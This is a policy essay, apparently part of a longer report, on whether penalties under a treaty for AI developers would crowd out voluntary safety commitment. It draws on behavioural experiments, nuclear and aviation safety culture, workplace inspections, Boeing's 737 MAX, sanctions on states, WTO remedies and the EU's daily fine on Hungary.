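Larger incentives don't reliably overcome the problem, although they do in the model of a penalty that backfires only when it is weak. Some studies in IZA World of Labor's review find that small rewards reduce prosocial behaviour and larger ones don't. But across the economists' experiments, larger rewards were no more effective than smaller ones, with raw averages of 0.038 and 0.056. In the social dilemmas, it made no difference whether each point a player spent on punishment removed one point or four from the person punished.

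How an authority explains an incentive probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. In Deci and colleagues' review, praise strengthened the motive that rewards weakened, and praise lets people know they did well without seeming like payment. Blood donors may accept a T-shirt as a sign of gratitude where cash would feel like a wage, and most donors in the successful studies were used to such gifts. When a payment or penalty comes without a reason, people supply their own, and the vaccine-hesitant adults assumed a bad one. Asnières gave parents reasons for its fine and the Haifa centres gave almost none, but the two fines differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. When Schmelz and Bowles presented climate rules to Germans as a shared moral duty, it made no real difference.

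### A law that people voted for

Treaties bind states that have agreed to them, so it matters whether people respond differently to a penalty they have chosen. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested this with a mild law, one whose fine is too small to deter a selfish person. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) reports the results, and an earlier version, *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002), describes the design in detail.

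Three strangers each received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot paid half a point to every member, so putting in all 20 cost a player 10 and gave 10 to each of the others. All three ended with 30 points if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The law required members to contribute everything and fined anyone who contributed less. A fine of 14 made a selfish player 4 points better off obeying, but with a fine of 4 that player was 6 points better off contributing nothing. Everyone played once and anonymously, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

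The experimenters imposed the law in some sessions and let each group decide on it by majority vote in others. Before learning the result, participants said how much they would contribute for each possible number of votes in favour, so Tyran and Feld could see how the same person reacted to different outcomes.

The severe fine almost eliminated free-riding. The mild fine made no significant difference when the experimenters imposed it, but groups that voted for it provided the common good about three times as efficiently as groups without a law. Deterrence can't explain the difference, because the fine was 4 points in both cases. Tyran and Feld also asked participants what they expected others to contribute. A vote in favour raised those expectations, and people who expected others to contribute tended to contribute too.

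The vote seems to have worked by showing conditional cooperators that others were also willing to cooperate. In Sliwka's model, an employer who controls her staff sends the opposite signal and discourages them. A penalty can therefore encourage or discourage people, depending on who chose it.

A treaty has an advantage over these groups because every party has consented, not just a majority. But the other parties learn little about a government's intentions if it joins under pressure from an ally, or if it expects the treaty to require nothing new, as Downs and colleagues suspect many governments do. In the experiment, the people who voted also had to pay into the pot. Under a treaty, governments would vote but companies would do much of the work, so an engineer whose company lobbied against the treaty might see it as a law imposed by outsiders. Consulting the companies would probably help,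 though no experiment here establishes how far consultation can replace a vote.

### Who punishes, and for how long

The social dilemma experiments allow some comparisons between kinds of punishment. The table gives the average increase in cooperation, in standard deviations.

| Circumstances | Effect of punishment |
|---|---|
| Participants play once | 0.32 |
| They play repeatedly, with a new group each time | 0.62 |
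| They play repeatedly with the same group | 0.92 |
| The experimenter imposes the punishment | 0.55 |
| Other players impose it | 0.78 |
| Punishing costs nothing | 0.52 |
| Punishing costs the punisher something | 0.78 |

Punishment by other players appears to work better than punishment from above, but Balliet and colleagues found that it no longer mattered who did the punishing once they allowed for the cost. Players usually had to pay to punish each other, while experimenters' fines were usually free. Balliet and colleagues had predicted that punishment by other players would work better because people suspect the powerful of serving themselves. They attribute the advantage of costly punishment to the concern for the group that it shows, although cheap punishment ought to have an advantage too, because people use it more. A central inspectorate might therefore do as well as mutual enforcement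 if the parties visibly bear its costs, but the experiments didn't test that.

The benefit also ranged from 1.27 in Australia to roughly zero in Russia. A global average is therefore a poor guide to what any one country's officials will do, and a treaty would need to work in both countries.

The evidence on withdrawing incentives is more reassuring than the early experiments suggest. Blood donors gave no less after an incentive ended than they had before it began. In rural India, teachers whose attendance schools monitored and rewarded were absent less often during the programme and afterwards. Conservation didn't fall below its normal level once payments stopped. In Senegal, most of the harm seems to have disappeared when people played the game with the reward before the one without it. Deci and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear drop after rewards ended.

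The results may differ because a puzzle is worth doing only if it's fun, while blood is useful to a patient whatever the donor feels about giving it. Blood donors also don't need to trust each other. In the experiments by Mulder and colleagues, where participants depended on each other, a sanction left them less trusting after it ended. The parties to a treaty depend on each other in the same way, so withdrawing a sanction may damage their trust more than the blood studies imply.

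### Rewards are not fines

Most of the evidence in these reviews concerns rewards, but a treaty would rely mostly on penalties. All 128 studies in Deci and colleagues' review concern rewards, as does the research on vaccination, conservation and blood donation. Balliet and colleagues found that rewards and punishments had similar effects on cooperation, which gives some reason to apply findings about rewards to penalties, but only findings about the total effect. The economists' data include 237 estimates from experiments that presented money as a loss to avoid. Their raw average was 0.040, compared with 0.048 for experiments that presented it as a gain. However, a fine implies wrongdoing in a way that losing a bonus does not.

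A penalty may crowd out more commitment than a reward because it implies an accusation and can't be refused. A donor who dislikes being paid can turn down the money and still see herself as generous. A company can't opt out of being fined, so a fine is more likely to provoke control aversion.

There is also a reason to expect penalties to crowd out commitment less than rewards do. An authority pays a reward every time someone does the right thing, and each payment reminds them that money is involved. It collects a fine only when someone does the wrong thing, so a careful company may go years without paying one, and its staff may seldom think about the penalty unless frequent inspections remind them of it.

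## What enforcement does to safety culture inside companies

Most of the experiments so far involve individuals deciding alone. A company's safety depends on many people, few of whom would ever pay a fine themselves, and on whether they tell each other what has gone wrong. The most relevant evidence for AI developers therefore comes from industries that have dealt with inspectors for decades, such as nuclear power, chemicals and aviation.

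### Why rule-following ranks lowest

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl accident. It refers to the shared habits and values that lead an organisation to put safety first when no rule or inspector requires it. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes the aim as a self-disciplined effort to improve safety beyond what laws and regulators demand. An operator that obeys every law may therefore still have a poor safety culture.

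The guide describes three stages. In the first, an organisation sees safety as an outside requirement and thinks complying is enough. In the second, managers care about safety even without pressure from a regulator, but they pursue it like any other business target, mostly through technical fixes and procedures. In the third, everyone tries to keep improving safety, and people understand how their own attitudes and behaviour affect it.

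Suppose a backup pump at a power station starts a little more slowly each month but stays within the legal limit. A first-stage operator records a pass. A second-stage operator sets a target for starting times and writes a new maintenance procedure if the pump misses it. A third-stage operator asks why the pump is slowing down and why nobody mentioned it earlier.

Rule-following ranks lowest partly because rules cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. A first-stage organisation reacts to each problem as it happens, blames the person who broke the rule, and gets defensive when outsiders criticise it, so it learns little. Obedience can also be dangerous, because workers who are used to accepting instructions may carry on when a hazard changes mid-job, when they should stop and consult their managers. Second-stage managers add controls and can't understand why safety doesn't improve as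 much as they expected.

The guide doesn't attribute the first stage to regulation, though a regulator who relied on fines might keep companies there by teaching managers that safety means avoiding fines. It describes organisations climbing the stages slowly and often showing features of several at once. All nuclear operators face strict regulation, so strictness alone can't explain why some climb further than others. The stages also summarise practitioners' experience. The IAEA did not compare operators under heavier and lighter penalties, as a test of crowding out would require.

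### Close watching and open threats

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, came closer to such a test by studying American industrial facilities that had promised to police themselves. From 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waived or reduced penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly, corrected them and took steps to prevent a repeat. A company could accept this offer sincerely or just for appearances. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to find out whose compliance improved afterwards.

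Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor record.

The results fit crowding-out theory well. A company that volunteers can regard the promise as its own, whereas one that signs under threat may lose interest once the threat is gone. Regulators' monitoring of competitors should help too, because it reassures conditional cooperators that their rivals aren't saving money by cheating. But regulators had more reason to threaten companies they distrusted, and those companies may have been less sincere from the start. Short and Toffel's analysis accounted for past compliance, but that is an imperfect guide to sincerity.

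Close monitoring is also a form of enforcement. Managers worry about an inspector's visit partly because a fine may follow, so the study doesn't show that monitoring would work if regulators had no power to punish. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace deterrence. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a short account of the study, cites an outside expert who says a lot of data link heavy penalties to better compliance. But Short suggests there that activists, who couldn't fine anyone, could do some of the monitoring.

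Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was no such evidence for those with bad ones. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities. That is a reasonable reward and saves inspectors' time, but if companies keep their promises because of scrutiny, relaxing it for long may weaken the behaviour that regulators are rewarding.

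### Going by the book

The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that inspectors can antagonise a company without fining it heavily. They were writing about American regulation after the reforms of the 1960s and 1970s. Legislators had suspected inspectors of being too friendly with industry, so they wrote detailed rules and left inspectors less room to overlook a violation. Bardach and Kagan thought that rules written with the worst companies in mind were often unreasonable when inspectors applied them to the rest.

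Suppose an inspector cites a well-run factory because a handrail is slightly too low, and ignores a worn hoist that no rule mentions. The manager, who used to ask the inspector for advice, now says as little as possible, has a lawyer contest the citation, and spends the maintenance budget on handrails. Bardach and Kagan warned that legalistic inspection could spread such resistance through an industry. The factory would become less safe, both because the manager resents the regulator and because the inspector no longer hears about the hoist.

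Their evidence came mainly from interviews and cases, which can show that resistance happens but not how much it reduces safety. Giving inspectors more discretion to overlook a minor handrail violation also makes it easier for them to overlook a dangerous hoist as a favour.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine the advantages of both approaches in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the base, and the regulator tries them first and uses them most. The higher levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation. A company that doesn't respond moves up a level, and one that reforms moves back down. An article in Competition Policy International describes compliance as the ultimate goal and deterrence as only one of several ways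 to achieve it.

The regulator starts with dialogue because many companies will cooperate if it treats them as responsible, and an early fine could spoil that. It also needs severe penalties because other companies will exploit a regulator that can only talk. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that having severe penalties available lets the regulator resolve most cases through dialogue. A regulator that could only send letters or close the company down would be in a weak position, because everyone would know it wouldn't close a large employer over a minor breach. Intermediate penalties make the threat believable.

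Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) identified a difficulty in this approach while studying how Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, dealt with cartels. She began with an older problem, the deterrence trap. Suppose a price-fixing agreement earns a company $10 million, and the regulator catches one cartel in ten. A fine has to exceed $100 million to make price-fixing unprofitable on average. If the company is worth $50 million, it can't pay, and its employees and customers suffer when it goes bankrupt. The regulator therefore needs companies to believe that price-fixing is wrong, and a skilful regulator can use the attention its penalties attract to make the moral case.

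The compliance trap arises when the law lacks political support. If business leaders see price-fixing as a technical offence and politicians don't contradict them, the business leaders can take the regulator's moral criticism as unfair and lobby against it. The regulator then risks its own standing if it moralises, and falls into the deterrence trap if it keeps to fines. Australia later made serious cartel conduct a crime, but Caron Beaton-Wells and Christine Parker found reasons to doubt that criminal sanctions deterred it much or that it was inherently criminal. A penalty can reinforce a norm by expressing condemnation, but Parker's account suggests that this works poorly when business leaders and politicians don't share that condemnation.

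Parker also surveyed Australian businesses about the ACCC. Those that saw it as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair did too, and they had better attitudes towards compliance. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite, though companies that already believe in the law may be more likely to see its enforcer as fair. Only a minority saw the ACCC as both strong and fair, as the pyramid's designers intended. The pyramid is also hard for inspectors to apply, because they have to judge each company's attitude correctly and be seen to treat similar companies alike.

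### A threat that nobody uses

Fehr and List (2004) tested whether holding a penalty in reserve makes people more cooperative in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*. Their participants included 126 students and 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, recruited mostly at an industry conference.

Participants worked in anonymous pairs, and each person started with 10 units. A unit was worth $2 to the executives and 20 cents to the students. The first player chose how many units to send to the second and asked for a certain amount back. The second player received three units for each one sent and could return as much or as little as they liked. In one version of the game, the first player could also threaten a fine of 4 units if the second player returned less than the first had asked for. The first player didn't receive the fine.

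These are the average results:

| | No fine available | Fine available but not threatened | Fine threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives: units sent | 5.9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Executives: share of tripled sum returned | 44% | 61% | 33% |
| Executives: first player's final earnings | 11.8 | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| Students: share of tripled sum returned | 32% | 53% | 35% |

Executives who threatened a fine ended up, on average, with the 10 units they started with, so they would have done as well by sending nothing. Those who could have threatened a fine but didn't averaged 16.5. Yet 23 of the 38 executives who had the choice made the threat, as did 50 of the 63 students.

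The executives who made no threat had also sent more money, so second players may have been repaying that generosity. After controlling for the amount sent, Fehr and List found that executives returned about 6 units more when the first player could have threatened a fine but didn't than when the first player made the threat, and over 4 more than when no fine was available. They attribute this to reciprocity, meaning that people respond to a threat with hostility and to a decision not to threaten with extra good faith.

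The threat of a fine reduced returns mainly among the executives. Students returned about as much under threat as they did when no fine was available. The fine was also too small to deter a selfish player, since an executive who received 19.5 units and was asked to return 13 could keep everything and pay only 4. A larger fine might have enforced the request, but the experiment doesn't show whether resentment would still have outweighed deterrence.

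The result supports the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid better than its peak. The game ended after one exchange, so a player who held back the fine could not impose it later, and holding back worked only as a gesture. A regulator that could punish but starts with a conversation makes the same gesture, which is impossible when the rules impose fines automatically.

The executives' behaviour also matches what some managers say about punishing their own staff. Fehr and List cite Truman Bewley's interviews with American managers, who thought that punishment "should seldom be used to obtain cooperation" and kept dismissal mainly for weeding out bad or incompetent employees. They also cite an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people worked much less when their employer described an incentive as a pay cut for shirking rather than a bonus for working.

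### Whether people report their mistakes

Aviation safety specialists worry most that penalties will discourage people from reporting near misses. A near miss can show what could cause a crash, but often only the pilots and controllers involved know about it. If they expect punishment, they have a reason to keep quiet.

In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were withholding reports that aircraft had come closer together than the rules allowed, because they feared sanctions. The chairman of their association described the problem on national television, and parliament responded with a law that came into force in August 2001. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the law gave controllers and pilots immunity from prosecution and discipline if they reported an incident within 72 hours, and made it an offence to reveal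 a reporter's identity. The immunity didn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. An employer could still retrain a controller or remove one who was no longer competent.

Air traffic controllers submitted 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group that promotes such systems. This rise exaggerates how much more candid controllers became, because most of the new reports concerned minor events that they had not previously reported. All 15 of the earlier reports concerned losses of separation, and reports of those rose to between 40 and 50. If the true number of such incidents stayed about the same, controllers had previously failed to report about two-thirds of them.

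Reports from pilots rose less, because pilots had been filing them for years. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, gives the increase as more than 75 percent. The authorities received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. They found many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and acted to reduce that risk. The Danish figures don't show whether flying became safer.

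The Danish law stopped penalizing people for mistakes they reported, but it also made reporting compulsory and allowed a fine for failing to report. Because an incident usually involves both a controller and a pilot, a controller who kept quiet risked being exposed by the pilot's report, while one who reported was protected. This combination makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from immunity and how much from the duty to report.

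New Zealand's experience suggests that the duty to report would not have been enough on its own. New Zealand also required reports and mostly barred prosecutors from using them, but other provisions of its aviation law still made careless mistakes an offence. According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator believed this was why many people in the industry hesitated to report.

Candour can also decline quickly. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam because the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reports in the aviation magazine *Flight International* that Europe's air traffic agency, Eurocontrol, blamed the prosecution for a 50 percent drop in reporting. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions at the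 time, but the direction of the change matches the Danish evidence. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that moved to confidential reporting saw a huge increase in reports.

Fear of penalties can damage a safety culture without crowding out anyone's commitment. A selfish controller would hide a mistake to avoid punishment, and so might a conscientious one who needs the income. A company would suffer the same harm if its engineers stopped writing down doubts that a regulator might later use against them. This harm is more practical to remedy than lost commitment, since a law can protect people who report. European Union rules on incident reporting have included such protection since November 2015, but Pont found that many people still had a limited understanding of it and that some organisations did not comply.

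### Inspections that reduced injuries

The best-designed study of inspections found that they reduce injuries. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random among companies in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, and there was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business.

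Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection. Comparing randomly chosen workplaces avoids this problem, which affects much of the older research on inspections.

Injuries are also a good outcome to measure, because they depend both on things inspectors can check, such as guards on saws, and on conduct they cannot verify, such as whether a supervisor sends an exhausted worker home. If inspections had improved the guards but made supervisors care much less about their workers, injuries might not have fallen. The average Californian workplace evidently did not respond like the company in the earlier numerical example, which did less safety work overall under a moderate penalty.

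The aviation evidence raises the possibility that inspected companies merely hid more injuries. But the data came from workers' compensation claims, which injured workers have their own reasons to file. Costs also fell proportionally more than the number of injuries, which is hard to explain by companies hiding minor injuries.

The study measures the effect of a whole inspection, including the visit, any advice, the orders to fix hazards and the fines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. An average could also hide losses at the most careful companies, just as the average donation in Senegal hid a drop among the most generous people.

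Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff's *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (2005) found that federal inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries more than inspections that didn't. This weighs against the view that only monitoring reduces injuries and fines only cause resentment, although inspectors impose fines where they find the most to fix, which may account for some of the difference. The reduction in injuries from an inspection with a penalty also shrank over time, from 19 percent in 1979–85 to 11 percent in 1987–91 and about 1 percent in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline.

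### Light oversight at Boeing

Commitment can also weaken where regulators do little. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to employees on Boeing's payroll. In its September 2020 report, the US House transportation committee called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and described intense pressure at Boeing to keep up with a rival Airbus model. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to play down the new software. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents who did the FAA's work said they had perceived undue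 pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The Boeing case is a problem for anyone who expects voluntary commitment to survive if regulators leave it alone. Boeing's engineers were under deadlines and a sales contract, material incentives that pushed against safety, even though they faced no heavy new penalty that could have crowded out their commitment. The effect of a treaty fine should therefore be compared with commitment under commercial pressure, which may be declining anyway.

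Boeing's history alone can't establish that light oversight caused the decline in its safety culture. Many observers trace the decline to the company's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. The FAA had also been delegating work to manufacturers for decades while they built safe aircraft. Closer oversight may have mattered mainly because inspectors would have noticed the decline earlier. The FAA may have had cultural problems too. McBride notes that the nuclear industry long treated safety culture as a matter for operators, and that awareness of its importance inside regulators grew only after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

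Boeing did pay some penalties. In 2015 it agreed to pay the FAA $12 million, about one hour of its revenue that year, to settle several enforcement cases, and promised to improve its compliance. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because Boeing had not kept all of those promises. The same year, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the MAX, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families.

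In February 2024 a group of experts that the FAA had convened on Congress's orders reported on Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews, the group found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company, and found that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Weeks earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. American accident investigators later blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of its factory workers, and called the FAA's surveillance ineffective. Boeing had by then paid the FAA two small sums and agreed to one very large settlement, but inspectors were still not watching its factories closely enough to notice that workers were leaving out bolts.

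## How states respond to sanctions and treaty penalties

The crowding-out experiments tested people, such as parents who were late to collect their children from day care. An obvious objection to applying them to treaties is that a treaty's parties are states, which can't feel guilty, resent an inspector or forget why they used to behave well.

Goodman and Jinks, who brought crowding out into international law in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, argue that the theory can apply to states because other theories of international relations already treat states as if they had human motives. Campaigners who shame a government assume that it minds disapproval, and scholars who explain wars or space programmes by a desire for status assume that states want to rank high for its own sake.

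The reply works against anyone who thinks shaming works psychologically. If British officials changed their vote on the Genocide Convention because they disliked being outliers, then officials have feelings that a fine could disturb. The reply doesn't work against a scholar who thinks shaming succeeds because investors and aid donors leave. It also doesn't show that an effect found in individuals carries over to governments, where many people take part in a decision. In *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012), a review of laboratory studies, Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher found that groups usually behave more like the selfish players in economic theory than individuals do. If governments resemble those groups, they have less commitment for penalties to crowd out.

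### Leaders, officials and voters

A better answer to the objection is to identify the people whose motives could change. Leaders have the most power over whether a state complies, and they take foreign penalties most personally, but they leave office. Officials stay longer and do most of the work that no foreign inspector sees, such as deciding whether to recheck an ambiguous reading at a nuclear plant.

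A penalty could change how officials argue for compliance without making any of them less honest. Suppose a lawyer in an environment ministry wants her government to honour a treaty. Without a penalty, she argues that the government gave its word. Once there is a fine, it is quicker to argue that a breach would cost €50 million. The finance ministry can reply that compliance would cost €80 million, and the meeting ends without anyone discussing the promise. The managers in Tenbrunsel and Messick's pollution experiments made a similar switch when they faced a weak sanction. But nobody seems to have studied the minutes of such meetings before and after a treaty gained penalties.

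The best evidence is about public opinion. Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit's *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018) studied Israeli opinion after the European Union decided in 2015 to label goods from West Bank settlements. Support for hardline policies and hostility to Europe both rose. In a survey experiment, Israelis favoured concessions only when they imagined a comprehensive boycott by a key ally. Timothy Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019), which used survey experiments in Russia, found little sign that sanctions made people rally round their government. The results may differ because the two countries' citizens do, or because the Russian government already had most of the support that a rally could bring.

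To show crowding out, a study would have to find people who agreed with the norm and came to care about it less because of the penalty. Voters' resentment alone doesn't show this. For example, an Israeli who favoured the settlements before the labelling decision and favours them more strongly afterwards had no commitment to the European position to lose.

### Pride in beating sanctions

Goodman and Jinks offer several historical cases as illustrations rather than tests. In the most vivid, apartheid South Africa, foreign pressure encouraged defiance, and people inside the nuclear programme took pride in beating the sanctions.

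In the mid-1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, and in 1977 the UN Security Council made an arms embargo compulsory for all members. South African engineers enriched their own uranium and built six nuclear weapons. Scientists cut off from foreign suppliers and conferences could take a working device as evidence that the country could manage alone. F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled the weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and disclosed them only in 1993.

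The case shows that sanctions can give people a new reason to build a nuclear bomb, but not that they destroyed an existing commitment, since nobody building the bomb was committed to non-proliferation. Pride didn't start the programme, because research on nuclear explosives had begun some years before the embargo.

South Africa also offers evidence that sanctions can weaken resistance. In March 1992 de Klerk asked white voters whether to continue negotiating an end to apartheid, and his supporters warned that a "no" would bring back sanctions and isolation. Nearly 69 percent voted "yes". Sanctions may have made the engineers more determined while making white voters more willing to accept change. It is hard to say how much they contributed to either result, because the government also faced an uprising at home and the end of the Cold War.

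After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of the US Congress tried each year to make China's normal trading terms, then known as most-favoured-nation status, depend on its human rights record. President Clinton adopted this condition in 1993, but in 1994 he dropped it and renewed the status, although China had not made the improvements he had asked for. A statistical study of these years by Quan Li and Cooper Drury, *Threatening Sanctions When Engagement Would Be More Effective* (2004), found that Chinese leaders yielded less to open economic threats.

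A leader who gives in to a public threat looks weak at home, but if he gives in privately he can present the decision as his own. This is close to control aversion, although the leader may be protecting his position more than his feelings. Another possible explanation is similar to the one that may account for the Haifa fines. By 1994 Chinese leaders had good reason to think that Washington would never carry out the threat, because American companies wanted the trade. They would have learned from each empty threat that they could safely ignore the next. American politicians were also more likely to make threats when quiet talks were going badly, so the threats may have accompanied Chinese stubbornness without causing it.

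Even these threats had some effect. In April 1994, weeks before Clinton's decision, China released Wang Juntao, one of the best-known prisoners from the 1989 protests, and let him leave for the United States. A threat can apparently bring a concession that is easy for a government to make without changing its view of dissent.

Czechoslovakia is the most instructive of Goodman and Jinks's cases because the outside pressure was on the government, but the people who changed were private citizens. The government signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. Communist governments wanted the agreement because it recognised Europe's post-war borders and promised more trade, and they accepted its human rights clauses in return. In January 1977 a group of citizens that included the playwright Václav Havel published Charter 77, which asked the government to honour those clauses. The police interrogated and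 jailed signatories, and the party newspaper, *Rudé právo*, described the charter as the work of foreign anti-communist and Zionist centres.

The government's acceptance of the norm was insincere from the start, so there was nothing for Western inducements to crowd out. The dissidents' commitment was real, and foreign support doesn't seem to have weakened it. But that support helped the party cast doubt on their motives. A Czech reader of *Rudé právo* had no easy way to check whether Havel wrote out of conviction or on instructions from abroad, though it is unclear how many readers believed the newspaper.

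These cases cannot establish how often pressure backfires, partly because they are a skewed sample. Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a threat that works usually ends the dispute before anyone imposes sanctions. The governments that do face sanctions are mostly those that had already decided to resist. A list of famous sanctions would therefore include many cases of defiance even if sanctions did nothing to make governments more defiant.

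### Whether a government may pay and carry on

International trade lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state that accepts the penalty for breaking a trade rule is entitled to keep breaking it, a question nobody asked about the Haifa parents who paid fines for picking up their children late.

When a government loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), it has a reasonable period to change the offending policy. If it doesn't, it can offer compensation, or the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation may not exceed the harm. Suppose a country bans foreign cheese. The ban costs foreign exporters $100 million a year, and the country's government would give up $300 million a year rather than offend its dairy farmers. The exporters' governments may impose tariffs that do $100 million of damage a year. The government can accept the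 tariffs, keep the ban and still consider itself $200 million a year better off than if it had lifted the ban.

Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the World Trade Organization* (2002) that the system exists to let governments break a promise and accept limited retaliation. Governments can't foresee every political pressure when they sign a trade agreement, so in Schwartz and Sykes's view they want a way out when keeping a promise would hurt them more than breaking it would hurt their partners. They limit retaliation to the amount of the harm so that the penalty for using this way out isn't excessive. John Jackson, a law professor who helped to inspire the WTO's design, disagreed, pointing to clauses in the WTO's dispute rules under which compensation and retaliation are temporary and full compliance is preferred to both.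 In his view, a government that loses a dispute has a legal duty to change its policy, even if it compensates its partners or accepts retaliation.

Jackson's reading of the text is more convincing. But Schwartz and Sykes are right that a penalty equal to the harm works like a price, and it meets Robert Cooter's definition of one except that the conduct remains forbidden. Crowding out depends more on which view trade officials hold than on which is correct. An official who agrees with Jackson will see retaliation as a sign of a broken promise, while one who agrees with Schwartz and Sykes will see it as the price of the breach.

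Governments comply with most WTO rulings even though the penalty is mild, which suggests that many of them value the system or their reputation within it. Since December 2019, however, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China, Brazil and others agreed in 2020 to arbitrate appeals in disputes among themselves. Years of enforcement evidently hadn't left every member indifferent to the rules, since some built a substitute when enforcement weakened.

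The best-known payment came out of a dispute over cotton. In 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies, then about $3 billion a year, depressed the world price and hurt its growers. It won, and in 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate. Brazil listed American goods on which it would raise tariffs and threatened to suspend American patents and copyrights too. In 2010, just before the tariffs were due to begin, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while Congress worked on a new farm law. The payments stopped in the autumn of 2013. A year later the United States paid a final $300 million, and Brazil gave up its right to retaliate. In all, the United States paid roughly $800 million, largely to keep subsidising its own farmers for a few more years.

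The payment looks like a purchase, and some members of Congress complained about it for that reason. Still, it probably crowded out very little commitment, because Congress had shown no earlier wish to cut cotton subsidies for the sake of Brazilian farmers. The United States had repealed one of the offending subsidies in 2006, and the 2014 farm law replaced others, so the payment may be better described as buying extra time than as buying a permanent right to keep the subsidies.

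Governments sometimes accept a penalty because they are committed to something else. The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones and lost at the WTO because it could not produce an adequate scientific risk assessment. From 1999 it accepted American tariffs on $116.8 million of its exports a year. European officials kept the ban because they and their voters thought the hormones might be dangerous. Someone who saw only that the EU accepted the tariffs and kept the ban would have wrongly concluded that it had simply judged the ban to be worth the money.

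### Hungary's million euros a day

The European Union has a stronger instrument than the WTO, since its Court of Justice can fine a member state directly. Its largest such penalty fell on Hungary. In December 2020 the Court held that Hungary was breaking EU asylum rules, and Viktor Orbán's government didn't change its policy. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every further day of delay, and called its failure to comply an "unprecedented and extremely serious infringement" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Hungary is ordered to pay a lump sum of 200 million euros*, 2024).

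Orbán called the ruling "outrageous and unacceptable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top EU court fines Hungary $216 million for flouting asylum law* (2024), and Hungary didn't pay. Telex's *Hungary misses deadline for paying €200 million fine imposed by ECJ* (2024) reported that the European Commission had sent a second demand and would subtract the money from Hungary's EU funds if it still didn't pay. In reply to a request for documents, the European Commission (2025) wrote that Hungary had neither paid nor reported any steps to obey the judgment. The Commission took the money anyway, and the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026) calculated that the total had reached €930 million by June 2026.

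Hungary's daily fine resembles a price more closely than almost any other penalty in international law. It charges a fixed amount for each day of breach, and the Commission collects it by deduction, much as the managers in Haifa added the fines to the monthly bill. The total is about €365 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the country's economic output. A government that gains votes from a hard line on migration might consider the fine worth paying.

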